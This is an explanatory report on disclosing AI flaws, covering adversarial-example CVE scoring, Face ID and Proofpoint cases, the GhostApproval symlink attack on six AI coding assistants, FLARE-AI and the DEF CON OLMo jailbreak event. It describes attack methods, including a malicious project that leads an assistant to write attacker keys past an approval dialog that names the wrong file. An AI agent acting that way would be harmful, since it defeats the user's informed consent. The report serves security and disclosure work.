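The attacks known in 2020 took between a few seconds and several weeks on ordinary computers. They are easiest for someone with a copy of the model, but Spring and colleagues point out that an attacker without one can also succeed by sending the model inputs and studying its outputs.

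They also criticise researchers' reliance on a small ε, which makes the mathematics manageable but is often unrealistic. Someone who can alter a picture file can usually alter all of it. In the physical world, an attacker may use a conspicuous object that people don't recognise as an attack. The note's examples include eyeglass frames that make a face-recognition system identify the wearer as someone else, and stickers on a closed test road that made a Tesla change lanes.

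### A CVE identifier for an algorithm

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if this flaw received a CVE identifier. Three of the four had also helped write the note. There was a precedent in CVE-2004-2761, which covers MD5, an old hash algorithm for which attackers can create two different inputs with the same hash. They worked through the CVE rules then in force:

1. **Was it a vulnerability?** The rules would have settled this if a vendor had acknowledged the flaw, but gradient descent has no vendor. MD5 at least has a standards body responsible for its specification. Without a vendor, an assigner can ask whether the flaw violates a security policy. Spring and colleagues suggested that an acceptable error rate could serve as the policy, since an attacker can raise the rate by sending inputs that would otherwise be rare.
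2. **How many identifiers did it need?** If programmers know a secure way to use a shared method, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. For example, computer arithmetic with decimals has known errors, but programmers know how to handle them. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so the rules called for a single identifier.
3. **Could CERT/CC assign it?** The flaw was public, it affected systems under customers' control, and it fell within CERT/CC's remit.

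The flaw seemed to qualify for a CVE identifier under a literal reading of the rules, but several of the researchers and analysts at CERT/CC thought it belonged in a list of weakness categories, such as the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A CWE entry describes a kind of mistake, such as a buffer overflow, while a CVE identifier refers to a vulnerability in a particular product, such as a buffer overflow in one web browser. The CWE list already had an entry, CWE-1039, for recognition systems that handle adversarial changes badly.

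The analysts gave three reasons. First, nobody owned the algorithm. Second, using gradient descent did not by itself make a system exploitable, because some models never receive input from an attacker. Third, many organisations require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, but the only known response to this flaw was to add layers of protection.

The last reason is about what organisations do with identifiers, which the rules did not allow assigners to consider. It is still a good practical objection, because an organisation that had to fix every known vulnerability would be in permanent breach. But an identifier might also prompt owners to ask whether they need a vulnerable system at all. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

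### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

Spring and colleagues' second thought experiment assigns an imaginary identifier, "CVE-tee", to a trained model. Xu and colleagues had designed a T-shirt pattern that stopped two object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, from detecting the person wearing it. Both were trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled pictures.

A model suits the CVE system better than an algorithm does. It is a file with a version, and people may use it for years. YOLOv2's public models had been available since 2016. The advice to owners can also be more specific. For example, a workplace could require uniforms, or it could switch to infrared cameras and a detector trained on infrared pictures, since clothing with a deceptive heat pattern is harder to make than a printed T-shirt.

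However, it is unclear which files the identifier should cover. Developers had released versions of Faster R-CNN for several programming frameworks, and other people had trained their own copies on COCO. Spring and colleagues also noted that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. Each new model would therefore be released with an open CVE identifier, so the identifiers would not help anyone choose a safer model. Researchers might also see an identifier as a criticism of their work and stop sharing models.

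The team expected models to add no more than several hundred identifiers a year, compared with the 20,000 that all software received in 2019. That figure now looks low, because Thiel estimated that people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone. It would hold only if related models shared an identifier.

### How the severity score reaches 10

An identifier usually comes with a CVSS score. In version 3.1, this is a number from 0 to 10 calculated from the answers to eight questions about the "reasonable worst case". Spring and colleagues' answers for VU#425163 are below, with the standard CVSS weights in the third column.

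| Question | Answer | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 | An attacker could send the input remotely |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 | Software can automate the attack |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 | Some systems accept input from anyone |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 | The user doesn't have to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | Selects the formula | A fooled model can change how a whole car or robot behaves |
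| Confidentiality | None | 0 | They left this out of the worst case |
| Integrity | High | 0.56 | The attacker controls the answer |
| Availability | High | 0.56 | A car forced to change lanes could crash |

The first four weights give the exploitability, and the last three give the impact:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Combined impact = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.8064

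Adjusted impact = 7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 5.76

Score = 1.08 × (5.76 + 3.89) ≈ 10.4

CVSS caps the result at 10.0, the highest possible score, even though the team assumed that no confidential data would leak.

The score depends almost entirely on the car. Suppose the same kind of classifier sorts holiday photos, and an attacker sends the user a doctored picture. The user has to save it before the app files it in the wrong album. The score falls to 4.3 because user interaction is now "required", scope is "unchanged", integrity impact is "low" and availability impact is "none".

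An algorithm has no single use, so it is scored on the worst use anyone can reasonably imagine. This is also why Spring and colleagues expected most trained models to score above 9. If nearly everything is critical, an owner can't use the scores to decide what to deal with first. The note has no severity rating. Its CVSS table shows a base score of 0 because the answers are blank, but a hurried reader could take the 0 to mean the flaw is harmless.

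### Decisions that depend on the owner

Spring and colleagues thought stakeholder-specific vulnerability categorisation (SSVC) would be easier to adapt to machine learning. An owner answers questions about the flaw and their own system, and follows a decision tree to an action instead of calculating a score. CISA used a similar tree to set its deadlines for the Langflow flaw.

Under this approach, two owners of the same detector can reach different decisions about the T-shirt. A shop that uses the detector to count visitors might reasonably do nothing. A factory that uses it to stop a robot when someone comes near should add another sensor, or stop relying on the detector until it has one. SSVC can therefore lead an owner to act even if there is no patch, but the owner still has to work out which action would help.

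Some of the answers can go in a public record. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists three for a prompt-injection flaw in the software platform GitLab: no known exploitation, not automatable, and total technical impact. The owner has to supply the rest. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), participants said that exposure and organisational context matter more as the number of reported flaws grows.

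Scoring schemes designed for AI may not help with misclassification. The scale that Anthropic and others drafted after the Fable 5 suspension rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, which has little bearing on a camera that fails to detect a person.

### Training on the attacker's pictures

The nearest thing to a fix is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. CERT/CC called it the only well-tested defence for a model that has to accept hostile input. In its standard form, the training program solves

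minimise over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(θ, *x* + δ), *y*)]

The "max" part searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that makes the classifier's output for each training picture as wrong as possible. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those altered pictures. The program alternates between attacking the model and training it to resist that attack.

Training a model on pictures altered to fool it takes a lot of computing. If the program uses ten gradient steps to alter each picture, a training update takes roughly eleven times as much computing as an ordinary one. The program also may not find the worst change to each picture, so a low loss does not prove that the model is safe.

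Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, as it did for the competition winner that Lohn and Hoffman described, though newer models may do better. One likely reason is that adversarial training makes the model ignore details that help it classify ordinary pictures but that an attacker can easily alter. The added robustness may be worth the lost accuracy for a system that attackers regularly probe, but it would make the holiday-photo app worse for little benefit.

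The protection is also mostly limited to the kinds of change used in training. A model trained against faint noise may still fail to detect someone in a patterned T-shirt, because the pattern changes some pixels greatly. Adversarial training therefore only alleviates the flaw. The note recommends combining it with tests against known attacks and ordinary protective layers around the model.

CERT/CC warned against two defences that need fewer resources: cleaning up the input before it reaches the model, and hiding the gradients an attacker would use. Neither works if the attacker knows about it. Nasr and colleagues found much the same five years later when they adapted their attacks to defences against prompt injection.

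### Face ID: an update to the models

Some misclassification flaws do have a responsible vendor and a CVE identifier. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (September 2019) disclosed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, the iPhone's facial recognition system. A 3D model made to look like the phone's owner could sometimes unlock it. Apple credited the discovery to Wish Wu of Ant-Financial Light-Year Security Lab and said it had addressed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

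For an iPhone owner, the Face ID fix worked like any other patch. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists versions before iOS 13 as vulnerable, so the owner could install the update and check the version number. Apple controlled the phone, the machine-learning models and the way new models were delivered. The security policy was also clear, because Face ID should never unlock a phone for a replica of someone's head.

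Tenable's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019) gives the Face ID flaw a score of 6.8, much lower than the algorithm's 10.0. It rates the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. The main reason the score isn't higher is that the attacker needs to be physically at the phone. The scoring questions have sensible answers here because Face ID has a clear purpose.

It is harder to judge whether Apple removed the cause, because the company did not publish a failure rate or describe its tests. A better 3D model might still have worked. The case is some evidence against Lohn and Hoffman's claim that machine-learning flaws are harder to patch, but the evidence would be stronger if Apple had shown that its new models resisted fresh attempts to fool them.

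Wu had planned to speak about a Face ID bypass at Black Hat Asia. According to 9to5Mac's *Cyber researcher cancels Black Hat conference appearance claiming to ’bypass Face ID’* (2019), he withdrew at his employer's request and said the method worked only on the iPhone X, under certain conditions. It is unclear whether his method used the flaw Apple later fixed.

### Proofpoint: scores in the email headers

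CVE-2019-20634 concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which filters out malicious email. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* explains that the product put its scores in email headers. An attacker could collect enough scores to train a copy of the classifier, study the copy, and write malicious emails that the real filter would rate favourably.

The Proofpoint record appeared on 30 March 2020, eleven days after VU#425163. Both describe attackers making a classifier give the wrong answer, but INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) scores the Proofpoint flaw at 3.7, or "low". An older version of the score, shown in CERT.hr's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), counts a partial loss of confidentiality and no effect on integrity or availability, so it covers the leaked information but not the malicious email that might get through as a result. A company that relied on the filter might reasonably consider the flaw more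 serious.

This identifier also covers the scores in the headers, which a vendor could remove. Removing them would make the classifier harder to copy, much as OpenAI made its models' final layer harder to steal by restricting its API. The classifier would still make mistakes, and an attacker could look for them by sending test emails and seeing which arrived.

### What has changed by 2026

The CVE rules still offer some support for giving VU#425163 an identifier. The version that took effect in August 2026 forbids assigners to decide solely on the basis that a product uses AI. It recommends an identifier whether or not a fix exists, and advises assigners to assign one if they can't reach a clear decision. But each record must name at least one affected product, and it is doubtful that gradient descent counts as one.

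Under the rules, a physical attack also should not count as a vulnerability unless the product has a security feature or claim that defends against it. Face ID would meet this condition, but the T-shirt case might not. It is unclear whether clothing in front of a camera is even a physical attack, because the rules' examples concern stolen and damaged hardware.

NVIDIA, which makes chips and AI software, opposes CVE identifiers for most models. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a fooled classifier is working as designed, and that the application around it is at fault for failing to detect or limit hostile input. It compares this to SQL injection, where the flaw is in the website, not the database. It makes a possible exception for deliberately backdoored models, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track.

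NVIDIA is right that an identifier adds little if it only repeats that all models have a certain weakness. Its comparison with websites is less convincing, because a website's developer can reliably keep text from acting as a command, but nobody can detect adversarial examples as reliably. NVIDIA also says CVE identifiers are for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", but the CVE rules don't require a fix. Face ID also fits its argument poorly, since Apple dealt with that flaw by changing the models.

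The CVE Program has found it hard to decide how to handle AI flaws. In December 2024, a board member urged it to set limits for them before outside organisations did, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2024). The next month, the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey about AI and CVE assignment. By October, its AI working group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. The draft focused on problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, and the group thought most issues arose in applications rather than in models (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

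In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) at the think tank RAND examined each part of a generative AI system, from the training data to the user interface, and identified 31 classes of vulnerability. They concluded that most differ fundamentally from software flaws and that many are only partially patchable. They advise organisations to treat some of them as structural risks and manage them with monitoring, limits on use and other safeguards. They also call for clear criteria for cataloguing AI vulnerabilities, which suggests that the question Spring and colleagues raised in 2020 is still open.

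The two kinds of label can be used together. An AI working group helped add a category for prompt injection to the CWE list in 2024, according to the entry's history at CIRCL (2024). The record for the GitLab flaw uses that category to describe the cause, and also gives a CVE identifier and the affected versions. GitLab's customers can therefore look up whether they need to update, even though prompt injection in general has no fix.

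This arrangement works only after someone reports a flaw in a particular product. CWE-1039 fairly describes the flaw in a camera that can't detect a person in a patterned T-shirt, but it doesn't list which cameras are affected.

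## GhostApproval and FLARE-AI: disclosure when many vendors share a flaw

On 8 July 2026 the security company Wiz described GhostApproval, a flaw it had found in six popular AI coding assistants, each from a different company. Unlike the misclassification flaw, which had no vendor to notify, this one had to be reported to all six companies, and they disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability. A week earlier, a group of researchers had released a demonstration of FLARE-AI, a website for sending one report about an AI flaw to everyone who needs it.

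### What the approval dialog left out

An AI coding assistant reads and edits the files in a programmer's project folder. Many assistants ask for approval before changing a file, so the programmer can stop a bad edit. Wiz's *GhostApproval* explains how an attacker can get around this check with a symbolic link, a file that only points to another file. A program that writes to the link normally changes the file it points to, which can be anywhere on the computer.

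The attacker publishes a project containing setup instructions and a link that looks like a settings file. A programmer downloads the project and asks the assistant to set it up. The assistant follows the instructions and adds the attacker's text to the "settings file". If the link leads to the list of keys that can log in to the programmer's computer, the attacker can log in without a password.

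Programmers have known about unsafe links since the early days of Unix. The newer problem was what the assistants showed their users. In Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant, the model's reasoning identified the file as a link to something else, but the dialog showed only a request to edit the settings file. Cursor and Google's Antigravity also showed the link's harmless name. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf changed the file first, then offered to undo the change. Augment showed no confirmation prompt, and it also followed a link to a file of fake cloud credentials and displayed them in the chat.

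The repair is ordinary programming, and getting six companies to act was harder. Before it shows the dialog, the assistant can determine where the link leads and warn the user if the file is outside the project. It should also write nothing until the user agrees. A tester can repeat the attack to check the repair, as with Langflow.

### How the six companies responded

| Product | When Wiz reported the flaw | Response by 8 July 2026 |
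|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | Fix on 27 May, CVE-2026-12958 |
| Cursor | 27 February | Fix on 5 June, CVE-2026-50549 |
| Google Antigravity | 26 February | Fix on 22 May, no decision yet on a CVE identifier |
| Claude Code | 14 February | Anthropic rejected the report on 15 February |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledgement on 24 February, no fix announced |
| Windsurf | 2 March | Acknowledgement on 23 June, no fix announced |

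Amazon took 83 days to release its fix, Google 85 and Cursor 98. Cursor would have missed a strict 90-day deadline by about a week. Cognition, which makes Windsurf, took 113 days just to confirm that it had received the report. Wiz waited at least 125 days after contacting each company before it published.

SecurityWeek notes that Google owns Wiz, which gave Wiz an interest in how Google's response looked. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* also reports that Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it. Amazon confirmed its fix in a public statement.

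A search for CVE identifiers on the day of publication would have found only two of the six products. OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, covers the flaw in all six, but a scanner that looks for CVE identifiers would not use it.

### Whether the user had agreed

Anthropic said the attack fell outside Claude Code's threat model, the set of attacks the product should withstand. Users must confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code starts work in it. In Wiz's attack, the user trusted a malicious folder and then approved the edit. In Anthropic's view, the user made a mistake, and Claude Code acted on both decisions as it should.

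Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. Someone who approves a change to a settings file has not agreed to let a stranger log in. Wiz did not claim to settle whether a tool should protect people from deceptive projects, but it noted that Amazon, Google and Cursor had chosen to fix the flaw.

Anthropic has a point about trust, because a programmer who trusts a malicious project may run its code, which could do the same damage without any link. But Wiz has the better argument about the dialog. The dialog is meant to let the user judge a particular edit, and the user can't do that if the dialog names the wrong file.

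The companies also disagree about the facts. Wiz found that Claude Code 2.1.173 and later versions warn users about such links. The day before Wiz published, Anthropic said that after an internal review it had added the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before it received the report. But Wiz lists Claude Code 2.1.42, apparently the version it tested, which should already have had the warning. Perhaps the warning did not cover Wiz's exact attack, but neither company has explained the discrepancy. Anthropic's original rejection, as Wiz quotes it, does not mention a warning.

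### Judging a model against its stated purpose

The dispute over Claude Code was about one dialog. It is often harder to say what a language model should do, because people use it for so many purposes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a process that starts with the developer's description of the model. The paper defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. This includes problems such as bias, which may involve no attacker.

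Under their proposal, the developer publishes an extended model card, a document that describes what the system is for, how well it should work and which weaknesses the developer doesn't plan to fix. For example, the card for a malware detector might promise false alarms on no more than 0.1 percent of harmless files. Disclosure then works as follows:

1. The reporter submits inputs and outputs, and explains which part of the card they contradict.
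2. The developer checks that the examples support the claim, then decides whether the problem is in scope.
3. If the developer rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine confidential data that the developer won't show the reporter.
4. If the developer accepts the report, an automated system keeps the examples and tests later versions with them, because retraining can bring an old flaw back.

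A developer could avoid criticism by writing a card that promises very little. Cattell and colleagues therefore suggest a "common use" rule, which brings a use into scope once it becomes widespread, even if the developer never listed it. They leave open how widespread a use must be. For the panel to work, developers would also have to accept its decisions, which they have little reason to do if the process is voluntary.

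### How much evidence a report needs

One successful attack proved that Langflow's ownership check was flawed, but a machine-learning system makes some mistakes even when it works as its developer expects. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for an update to the training data. A simple, repeatable way to get any email past the filter matters much more.

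A reporter therefore often needs statistics. Suppose a model card says that a safety filter misses 1 percent of harmful requests, and a reporter sends 100 such requests and gets five through. If the card were right and each request were independent, five or more would get through only about 0.3 percent of the time, so the report would be good evidence that the card is wrong.

The evidence is reliable only if the examples are chosen fairly. A person who sent 2,000 requests would expect about 20 misses even if the card were right. If they submitted those 20 with just 80 requests that the filter had blocked, the filter would appear to fail 20 percent of the time. The developer may alone have enough data to correct this, but it could also dismiss a valid report by claiming the sample was biased. Cattell and colleagues want an independent panel partly to settle such disputes.

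### Testing flaw reports on OLMo

Cattell and Ghosh helped test the process at DEF CON, a hacking conference, in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money.

The organisers gave participants a model card with intentionally unachievable claims. The card said that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard, a separate filter, would prevent harmful uses. To win a prize, a report had to describe something important, support it with evidence and show that it contradicted the card. The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts. Spot checks found several cases in which a participant's data did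 not support their argument.

The judges sent most submissions back at the first stage of review. The most common problem was that a participant had shown one example of a known type of failure, such as a single jailbreak, without showing that it happened systematically. Some participants found this frustrating, so the judges introduced $50 prizes for interesting single prompts and kept $500 prizes for systematic flaws. Participants then submitted many single jailbreaks, which they could mass-produce, and the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day.

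One security engineer began with single jailbreaks and objected to both the original standard and the later change. After several discussions with the judges, he showed that he could systematically get past WildGuard and eventually earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think the small prizes kept him interested long enough to learn what a good report required. They recommend rewarding single examples, within limits.

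The judges also had to decide what was harmful. The same answer could be acceptable or dangerous depending on why the user wanted it, and some material was illegal or taboo in one culture but not in another. Some reports required expertise in law or chemistry. The judges had experts to consult, but a company with a wider range of users might need many more. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

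The way the organisers had connected the two models caused another difficulty. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, but this did not guarantee a refusal. The setup was more permissive than the judges had expected, and participants couldn't see it, so many of the reports reflected this connection. A card that describes only the model would not cover this kind of flaw.

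The event did not fully test Cattell and colleagues' proposal, which called for an independent panel to hear appeals. The judges came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, which worked together on OLMo's safety. Volunteers helped participants argue their cases, but this did not provide an independent appeal.

One policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. The judges then changed the model card to say that OLMo was not for legal advice. The card no longer contradicted the model's behaviour, but the behaviour stayed the same. McGregor and colleagues expected the change to prevent harm among responsible users, but it does little for someone who never reads the card. They also expected later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the jailbreak reports, but did not report a retest.

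### Publishing when there may be no fix

Coordinated disclosure assumes that a vendor can use the waiting period to prepare a fix. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues point out in *Mind the Gap* that preparing one may be impossible for an AI flaw, and they consider how responsible disclosure should then work an open question. It can also be unclear who should act, since a flaw may come from one company's training data, another's weights or a third company's application.

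The case for early publication is strongest when waiting achieves little. Users who know about a flaw can avoid the risky feature, companies that build on the model can limit what it can do, and other developers can check whether their own models share the flaw. Publicity may also make vendors act. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that disclosure greatly speeds up the release of software patches, though this is weaker evidence about flaws that nobody knows how to patch.

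The case for restraint in publishing is that an attack on a flaw with no fix may keep working long after it is published, especially on downloaded copies of open-weight models. It may also work on models whose developers have not been told about it. McGregor and colleagues warn that a public report can give attackers a guide before anyone has had time to respond.

Bieringer and colleagues suggest a compromise in which organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches. Developers could use each batch in their next round of training, and would have time before its release to restrict access or add other defences. This would spread the work of collecting examples, but users might remain unaware of a serious flaw until the next batch. Bieringer and colleagues also recommend focusing on which weaknesses attackers actually use, because researchers already know that almost every model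 has some.

Companies may also refuse to share details that reveal a private model or its data. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that investigators identify the underlying cause and reproduce it on a public model, so that other developers could test their own models without access to the original. Their example is a string that makes a language model repeat its training data, as in the attack on ChatGPT. The approach only works if the investigators have found the real cause, which may be difficult.

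Whether to publish should depend on what vendors could do with more time and what users could do with the information. For GhostApproval, three companies used the time to release fixes. By July, Augment and Cognition had not announced one, and their customers could protect themselves by not using the assistants on unfamiliar projects. Wiz therefore had good reason to publish. It is less clear that Wiz needed to include a working example, although the method is simple enough that leaving out the example would probably not have delayed attackers much.

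### One report for several recipients

FLARE-AI began with a survey of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including those of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, security organisations and public databases. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Security researchers among these experts used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. The team identified five problems.

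| Problem | What Longpre and colleagues found | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
| People can't find the right place to report | Many researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels | A directory of 15 reporting systems, with advice on when to use each |
| Each system accepts different problems | Some take only vulnerabilities or incidents, and their categories often don't match | A form that accepts any kind of flaw and then classifies it |
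| Forms ask for different information | The number of fields ranges from 7 to 53, and most forms don't ask specifically for details such as the model version | Six required fields and up to 30 in total |
| Recipients rarely share reports | There is little evidence that developers tell competitors about flaws their models may share | One report that several organisations can receive |
| Reporters get little guidance on illegal material | Only one of the 12 systems offers guidance on child sexual abuse material | A warning at the first step, with directions to the proper authorities |

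The experts wanted different things from the form. People who report flaws wanted it to be short, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both by showing only the questions that apply to the case. A reporter works through eight steps, which include the following:

1. The reporter says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers to the first two questions determine which later questions appear.
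2. The reporter identifies the affected system. Developers asked for the exact version and how the reporter reached the model, because the same model can behave differently on a website and inside another company's product.
3. The reporter describes the flaw and its effects, and can add evidence and instructions for reproducing it. The form also asks about plans to publish, which only two of the 12 existing systems did.
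4. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that both people and software can read. The reporter can download it without sending it to anyone, and FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy.
5. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the affected system and type of flaw. The reporter chooses which of them should get the report.

The paper includes a sample report about the theft of OpenAI models' final layers. The sample lists real harm as having occurred, although the researchers carried out the attack with OpenAI's permission. It also names only OpenAI, even though Google's API had the same flaw. The report is only an illustration, but it shows that routing reports well still depends on someone classifying the flaw correctly and recognising who else might have it.

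*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a complementary approach in which recipients subscribe to subjects. Meta, for example, could receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency could follow all reports about cybersecurity. Reporters would then not have to identify every organisation that needs to know.

### What worked at launch

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the FLARE-AI demonstration on 1 July 2026. When it opened, visitors could complete the form, download a report and get a list of suggested recipients. FLARE-AI could automatically deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to accept them, and the team was still working on connections to others.

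According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, which CERT/CC uses to coordinate vulnerability reports. CERT/CC also published the note about misclassification. Specialists will review reports that arrive through this connection and, if necessary, contact the affected companies. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes. It is unclear how many reports have come through FLARE-AI since the launch, or how many of the planned connections now work.

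CERT/CC's involvement matters because the person who finds a flaw may not know which other products have it. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI project, said reporters usually don't check every vendor for the same weakness. Wiz did test several products, but three weeks passed between its first report and its last. A coordinator might have contacted all six companies at once and looked for others with the same flaw. But a coordinator could not have forced Augment and Cognition to release fixes. FLARE-AI also has no independent panel to settle a dispute like the one with Anthropic.

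Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also warn that attackers would value a flow of reports about unfixed flaws, that people could misuse the delivery system, and that larger companies may find it easier than smaller ones to process the reports automatically.

### Whether AI flaws need a separate process

One objection to a separate disclosure system for AI is that coordinated vulnerability disclosure already exists. GhostApproval involved AI assistants, but it still went through the usual process and resulted in two CVE identifiers. A second set of forms, catalogues and coordinators could split information between two places and give reporters more to learn. McIlvenny advises AI researchers to learn from security practice and adapt it where necessary.

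Many AI flaws, however, fall outside the scope of security programmes. Companies often exclude bias, misinformation and other objectionable content from their bug bounties. Google, for example, recognised four categories of prompt attack but accepted only three in its vulnerability programme, and directed content problems elsewhere. OLMo's false legal advice could cause harm without anyone attacking the system. Bieringer and colleagues go further and argue that merely adapting existing security processes is "doomed to fail", because the causes, owners and fixes of AI flaws are much less certain than those of software flaws.

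This seems too pessimistic for GhostApproval and other flaws in ordinary code, but it is more convincing for a flaw that needs statistical evidence and a judgement about what the model is for. FLARE-AI largely avoids the duplication problem because it can send security flaws to CERT/CC and other problems to organisations that handle them. The objection applies more to Cattell and colleagues' proposal for a separate catalogue of AI flaws, which would need its own rules, staff and disputes procedure. But FLARE-AI could still become one more form to fill in if recipients keep asking for their own forms as well.

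### Reports that contain illegal material

A good report normally includes the output that shows the flaw, but if that output is child sexual abuse material, possessing or sending it may be illegal whatever the person's reason. Thiel faced a similar problem with LAION-5B and had to rely on authorised organisations to examine the images.

FLARE-AI therefore begins with a question about this material. If the reporter answers yes, it blocks the normal submission and directs them to the appropriate authorities. Child-safety experts wanted the warnings to appear under several categories, because a reporter might describe the problem as harm to children or a violation of human rights.

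Some of these experts suggested letting people submit a separate report that names the affected model but leaves out the prompts and pictures. This would let a developer learn about the risk without receiving illegal material. FLARE-AI's published design blocks these reports entirely, which is safer for the reporter, but the developer has to learn about the flaw some other way.

### Legal protection for researchers

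Researchers can face legal trouble even if they never handle illegal material, because finding a flaw may require breaking a service's rules or getting around its safeguards. After the repeated-word attack, for example, ChatGPT began to flag that request as a breach of its terms, so anyone retesting it risked losing their account. Jailbreak tests can also look much like attacks in account monitoring.

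A safe harbour protects people who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules. It may come from a law or from a company's promise not to sue or ban researchers. McGregor and colleagues note that hackers and software companies took decades to develop a productive relationship, with protections for people who report flaws. They want similar protection for independent testing of language models, even where a company has no formal reporting programme.

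Existing legal protection for researchers is incomplete. Longpre and colleagues describe exemptions in US copyright law that allow some research on protected systems, and international efforts to protect people who work within authorised disclosure programmes. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends both legal protection and clear rules of engagement. Such rules could, for instance, require researchers to use only their own accounts and stop once they have enough evidence, which would make it harder for an attacker to pose as a researcher.

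A flaw that affects many products complicates this, because one company's promise does not bind the others. Someone who tested the six coding assistants could need permission from six companies. FLARE-AI lets researchers leave out their contact details, which offers some protection, but a developer then can't ask them for missing evidence. The developer's own logs may still show which account the researcher used.

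## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: legal duties when a fix may not exist

CERT/CC can't make a company act on a report it passes on, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places legal duties on manufacturers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027 they must also follow prescribed rules for handling vulnerabilities. The Act's wording suits ordinary software well, but it is harder to apply to a model flaw that nobody knows how to remove.

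### What manufacturers must do

Part II of the Act's first annex contains the duties for handling vulnerabilities. A manufacturer must:

- Keep a machine-readable software bill of materials that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies.
- "Address and remediate" vulnerabilities without delay, including through security updates, and keep these separate from new features where feasible.
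- Test and review the product's security regularly.
- Publish details of fixed vulnerabilities once an update is available. In justified cases it can wait until users have had a chance to install the update.
- Adopt and enforce a policy on coordinated disclosure, and give an address for reports.
- Distribute updates securely and promptly, normally free of charge, with advice for users.

Some of these duties are hard to apply to AI. The Act defines a component as software or hardware, and software as computer code. Model weights aren't code, so it is unclear whether a bill of materials has to list the model, let alone its training data. Manufacturers must also publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, but it is unclear whether this covers a flaw they have only alleviated. However, a separate annex requires them to tell users about known circumstances that may create significant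 security risks.

These duties last for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time. That is a long time for a language model. Anthropic, for example, stopped offering Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface within a year of releasing it. After a substantial change, a manufacturer can choose to provide fixes only for the newest version of its software, but users of older versions must be able to switch for free and without paying to adapt their equipment. A replacement model that needed a faster computer would probably fail this condition.

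### Which AI systems the Act covers

The Act covers a product and any remote processing it needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer is responsible for that processing. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that software people use only through a browser is not itself a product. The same hosted model can therefore fall inside or outside the Act, depending on how people access it.

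| Arrangement | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A model installed in a device or program | Covered as part of the product |
| A phone app that needs a model on its maker's own servers | Both covered |
| An app that uses another company's hosted model | App covered, but the hosted model probably isn't part of it |
| A chatbot available only in a browser | Not itself a product |
| An open-source program that its developer doesn't monetise | Outside the manufacturer's duties |
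| Model weights published without a program | Unclear, because of the definition of software |

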